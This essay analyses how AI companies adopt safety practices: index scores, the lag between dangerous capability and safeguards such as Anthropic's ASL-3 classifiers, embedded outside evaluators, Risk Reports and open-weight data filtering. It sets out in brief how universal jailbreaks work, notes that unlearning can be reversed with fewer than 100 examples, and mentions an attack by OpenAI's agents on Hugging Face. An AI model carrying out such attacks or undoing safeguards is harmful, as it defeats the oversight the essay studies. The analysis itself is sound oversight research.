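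In one case Anthropic followed OpenAI. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index with a public whistleblowing policy, and the institute urged four rivals, including Anthropic, to match it. Anthropic had published one by June 2026, while Google DeepMind and Meta had shared only some details or related policies. OpenAI had published its policy after journalists revealed that the policy restricted what former employees could say about the company, not to outdo its rivals.

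### How much of the change is real

A change of 0.16 in a score gap is small compared with some of the swings in the index. DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months, then fell to 0.47 over the next seven. It had no safety framework throughout, and it seems unlikely that its practices improved that much and then collapsed. The December panel had two new members and gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, which may explain part of the rise. Scores are probably steadier for companies such as OpenAI, which give reviewers much more to read. But changes in the measurement could still explain most of the narrowing between OpenAI and Anthropic.

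The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, then 33, 35 and 37 in the next three. Between July 2025 and July 2026, it dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks and added indicators for military use and serious incidents. These changes were all in the current harms area, where OpenAI's grade fell from a B to a C. Some of that fall may reflect the new indicators rather than worse behavior.

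Only four of the six reviewers from July 2025 were still on the panel a year later, and three others had joined. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores with the same people or the same weights. The best remedy would be for the current panel to regrade some of the 2025 evidence without knowing its date. If the new grades matched the originals, we could trust the trend much more.

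Adding companies to the index changes the average score but doesn't directly affect the gap between any two companies. The average for Anthropic's followers fell from 1.19 in July 2025 to 1.10 in July 2026, but only because Alibaba Cloud and Mistral joined with low scores. The average for the six followers included in both years rose from 1.19 to 1.27.

Letter grades can also mislead, though this is a smaller problem. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text. A reader comparing the scorecard's letters with those from December 2025 would think OpenAI had dropped a grade, but its score had fallen by only 0.03 points.

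The index also rewards disclosure. Reviewers work from public documents and a voluntary survey, and answering the survey is one of the indicators. Meta's score rose in 2026, when it answered the survey after not doing so in December 2025. xAI answered in December but not in 2026, when its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Part of Meta's gain and xAI's loss may therefore come from what they told the reviewers rather than from how they handle dangerous models. xAI's fall is still more convincing than OpenAI's small gain, because it is much larger and xAI also did worse in governance and safety frameworks.

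SaferAI's assessments and the index are not fully independent. SaferAI analyzed safety frameworks for the index's July 2025 edition and supplied evidence for the 2026 one, although the institute's reviewers set the grades in 2026. The two can still disagree. Google DeepMind's index grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C+ between July and December 2025, and during that period the company published the version that SaferAI marked down for vagueness. The panel may have given more credit for the wider range of risks that the new version covers.

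Both measures depend on companies doing what they write. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report those results. SaferAI scores the promise whether or not the company keeps it. The index panel can take a missing model card into account, but it has to assume that published reports are truthful, and it can't see how much companies spend on protecting model weights.

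## Measuring the gap in safeguards actually used

A company may protect its models better or worse than its promises suggest. To judge whether a safeguard came late, we need the date when the company began using it and the date when its own model became dangerous enough to need it. The time between them is the capability-adjusted lag, which is negative if the safeguard came first.

This measure can reverse a ranking based on the calendar, as three invented companies show.

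| Company | Model becomes dangerous | Safeguard in use | Calendar lag | Capability-adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | March | May | 0 | 2 months |
| Fast copier | January | June | 1 month | 5 months |
| Slow copier | February of the next year | December | 7 months | −2 months |

The slow copier adopted the safeguard last, but it was the only one of the three companies that never had a dangerous model without it. The fast copier was the worst of the three, even though it adopted the safeguard almost as early as the leader.

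The two kinds of lag are related:

follower's capability-adjusted lag = calendar lag + leader's capability-adjusted lag − capability gap

The capability gap is the time between the leader's model becoming dangerous and the follower's model becoming dangerous. For the slow copier, the calculation gives 7 + 2 − 11 = −2 months. A company whose models are far behind therefore has time to wait, but one that is three months behind has at most three months to copy the safeguard, and less if the leader was late itself.

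The date a model became dangerous is the least reliable part of this measurement, because usually only the company can estimate it. A company that is slow to admit the danger will look as if it acted promptly.

### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the next level, ASL-3, which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

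ASL-3's classifiers are meant to stop long, connected help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards repeatedly. Anthropic didn't try to block every commonly available fact. It expected people to find new jailbreaks, and planned to generate similar ones and train a new classifier on them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are very large files, so a thief who has to copy them slowly is more likely to get caught.

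OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, and Google DeepMind on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), all three companies added stronger protections because their tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

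| Company | Safeguards in use | Days after Anthropic | The company's position on its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | 0 | It had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | 17 July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | 56 | It treated the model as highly capable in biology, as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind | 1 August 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | 71 | The model had reached an early warning level |
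| xAI | By 20 August 2025 (Grok 4) | At most 90 | Its final framework dropped the specific thresholds |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe couldn't happen without it |

These calendar lags are much shorter than the ones for publishing frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both followed Anthropic within eleven weeks, but they could hardly have designed and tested such a system from scratch in that time. More likely, several companies had been preparing for the same danger, and their models approached it at about the same time. Anthropic had also published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, so its rivals may have copied them long before Anthropic put them into effect.

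xAI is harder to place. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and described filters against biological and chemical weapons in a model card dated 20 August. The date of the card only shows when the public could read about the filters. Under Meta's rule, the capability clock might never start, however dangerous the model was, as long as a rival's model could give the same help.

The official capability-adjusted lag is zero for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because each announced the possible danger and the safeguards with the same release. This is partly because companies test a model before launching it and then announce both together. A positive lag would require an error in the tests, and outsiders would probably not hear about such an error.

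We can at least put limits on how late each company's safeguards were. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't need ASL-3. If that was a mistake, its safeguards were up to 87 days late, counting from that model's release. If OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, was already dangerous, OpenAI's safeguards were 92 days late. Nobody has shown that either model was dangerous. But if Claude 3.7 Sonnet was and o3 wasn't, Anthropic introduced its safeguards late even though it did so before OpenAI, which was on time.

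Measuring from the release date also misses dangers that begin earlier. Staff use a new model for weeks or months before customers get it, and a thief could steal it during that time. Outsiders don't know when each company first ran a dangerous model internally, or how that model was protected then. They also can't measure how often the filters fail, because they see only the jailbreaks that somebody finds and is allowed to publish.

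A safeguard's requirements can change just before it comes into use, and a record of adoption dates alone would miss the change. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change and called it a minor revision.

OpenAI has since been clearer about a different danger, declaring in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This statement gives outsiders a firm latest date to start measuring from, which "we can't rule it out" doesn't. That date still isn't the day the model first had the ability, because OpenAI had warned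 in an earlier assessment that Astra might reach that level.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

A company could let outsiders check these dates and its safeguards. Until recently, companies mostly gave outsiders access to a model shortly before or after its release, and they kept control over what the outsiders published. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions.

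In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations 32 days later, on 16 November.

The four are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and only some are public in detail.

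| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | Limited to an agreed scope; contact mainly with approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and many old transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
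| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Can the assessor disclose that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic's program covers six people. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also stresses that the company can't veto their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes a team of six, so headcount isn't the main difference between the companies.

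Limited access makes it harder for outside assessors to measure which safeguards a company actually uses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees can tell an outsider what to look for, which matters most when the outsider doesn't yet know what is wrong.

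In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The pilot also includes some valuable work. METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's assessment is less of a public check because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

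So OpenAI followed quickly, but it adopted a weaker version. Recording only the 32 days would hide this.

This is still one of the debate's best examples of a company responding to a rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, made in the same month. But there were other pressures. NPR connects the pledge to public alarm over an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a promise to work with external auditors or evaluators. In November OpenAI presented its program as fulfilling the Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Competition may have produced the pledge, while the Accord set the standard OpenAI has met so far.

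Anthropic's better terms don't solve the problem of verification either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was a serious test of those terms. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could speed up other developers.

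A committee of British MPs then asked about the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give them the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Withholding the missing pages is reasonable if they explain how to make AI research faster, because publishing them could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is independent and competent.

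Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. Gyges is right that this is very different from a bank regulator. But METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, and its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it is willing to embarrass the company.

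Payment is a larger problem for Anthropic's other arrangement, in which it pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself would prefer pooled or government funding.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test, but scientists still have poor methods for determining whether passing it means that a model is safe.

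GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots don't provide continuous coverage, though later phases might.

### Who has followed Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic began publishing regular Risk Reports on 24 February 2026. Unlike a system card, each report covers the company's models as a group and explains how their abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards relate. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 was similar, and METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025, so the practice took at least nine months to become regular.

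By early December 2026, no other company had clearly followed with its own Risk Report. If we count the others as not having followed yet, the calendar lag is at least a little over nine months, already much longer than OpenAI took to announce embedded assessors. A Risk Report is also a greater burden, because the company has to write down its overall judgment of the danger and do so again a few months later.

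Others came closest to adoption through METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. Participants could still decide which non-public facts appeared in the report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated and to examine each company as a whole. OpenAI later gave METR updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire.

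Having one evaluator ask every company the same questions is in one respect better than having each company copy Anthropic and write its own Risk Report. Each company would choose its own definitions and emphasis, which would make the reports hard to compare. Using one evaluator also lets companies get credit for openness without putting their names to a conclusion about their own risk.

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows why the outside check matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's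 indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two careful groups with much of the same evidence could therefore choose different dates for when a company reached a capability. The dates are even more uncertain for companies that allow no outside review.

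### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can't fix a safeguard a few months late. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%.

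Moonshot's safeguard lowered the new Kimi model's score on hacking tasks from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. The previous Kimi model scored 33%, so the safeguard reduced the increase from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. Even with the safeguard, the new model is much more capable of cyberattacks than the one it replaced.

Moonshot's choice of safeguard still makes sense for an open-weight model. Filters on its servers wouldn't cover downloaded copies, so the company had to change the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful topics out of the training data seems to resist tampering better than teaching a finished model to "unlearn" them. Researchers have reversed unlearning by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering also seems to work better against complex dangers, such as weapons development, than against simple ones,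 such as offensive text.

Some of the dangerous knowledge that developers filter out is also useful. Programmers need to understand attacks to defend against them, so heavy filtering may make a model worse at coding. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that customers might care about, which is evidence against the idea that competition always pushes developers to put performance ahead of safety. Its motive isn't clear, however, and one company's decision is weak evidence that other open-weight developers will follow.

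Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release. From then on, it couldn't make anyone switch to a safer version, and a recall would require everyone with a copy to delete it. People could also share copies and train away whatever restrictions remained. If an open-weight model is published without a safeguard, the capability-adjusted lag may therefore never end for some copies, no matter how quickly the developer responds to complaints.

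Estimates of how long these developers have range from about three months to less than a year. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used general benchmark scores to calculate a gap of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December.

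A three-month capability gap is longer than the 56 and 71 days that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took to match Anthropic's biological safeguards. A developer three months behind that copied at that speed would have adopted the safeguards in time, if Anthropic had. But three months is far shorter than the 17 months Meta took to adopt a framework, or the nine months so far for Risk Reports. A developer that followed at those speeds would have a model as capable as the leader's for most of a year, or longer, before adopting the matching practice.

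The calculation is rough because a general benchmark doesn't measure skill with biological weapons or cyberattacks, where the gap may be larger or smaller. OpenAI declared Astra's hacking ability critical on 1 September 2026. If the three-month gap applied to hacking too, open-weight models would reach that level around early December, and the most useful time to build in a safeguard would be before then.

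Open weights do make these lags easier to measure. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement, so it needed no one's approval and no one could remove its findings. Outsiders can find out roughly when an open-weight model became dangerous and which protections are built in, although they can't see what the developer does with unreleased models. The developer of a closed model can still repair a safeguard, but outsiders may never learn that it needed repair.

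### Promises and conduct

Companies' pledges are a poor substitute for these measurements. Wang and colleagues gave companies low scores on their White House commitments but counted only disclosed work, so the companies may have kept more of their commitments than they got credit for. If the commitment was to public transparency, though, not disclosing the work breaks it.

The most detailed account of a company's compliance with its own framework comes from the company itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways it had not met the policy's exact requirements. It finished one set of tests three days late. It replaced some of its planned autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several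 attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the required safety margin, under which a model had to be safe even if the company scaled up its training sixfold.

Anthropic concluded that neither its late tests nor its weak testing techniques had created more than minimal risk. That seems right for the tests, since a three-day delay hardly matters. The weak techniques are more troubling, because they could lead the company to recognize a model's new capabilities too late.

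Anthropic also changed several of the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse, and it revised the policy to acknowledge that its methods couldn't reliably show the sixfold margin. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they meant that the same conduct would count as compliance the following year. A study of promises and conduct should therefore compare a company's conduct with its original promise as well as with the current text.

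By that standard, OpenAI's program for embedded assessors falls short of Altman's pledge, even if it satisfies the White House Accord. Mowshowitz recommends welcoming the program and its credible assessors while being clear that it isn't what Altman promised. OpenAI may still fulfill the pledge late. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.
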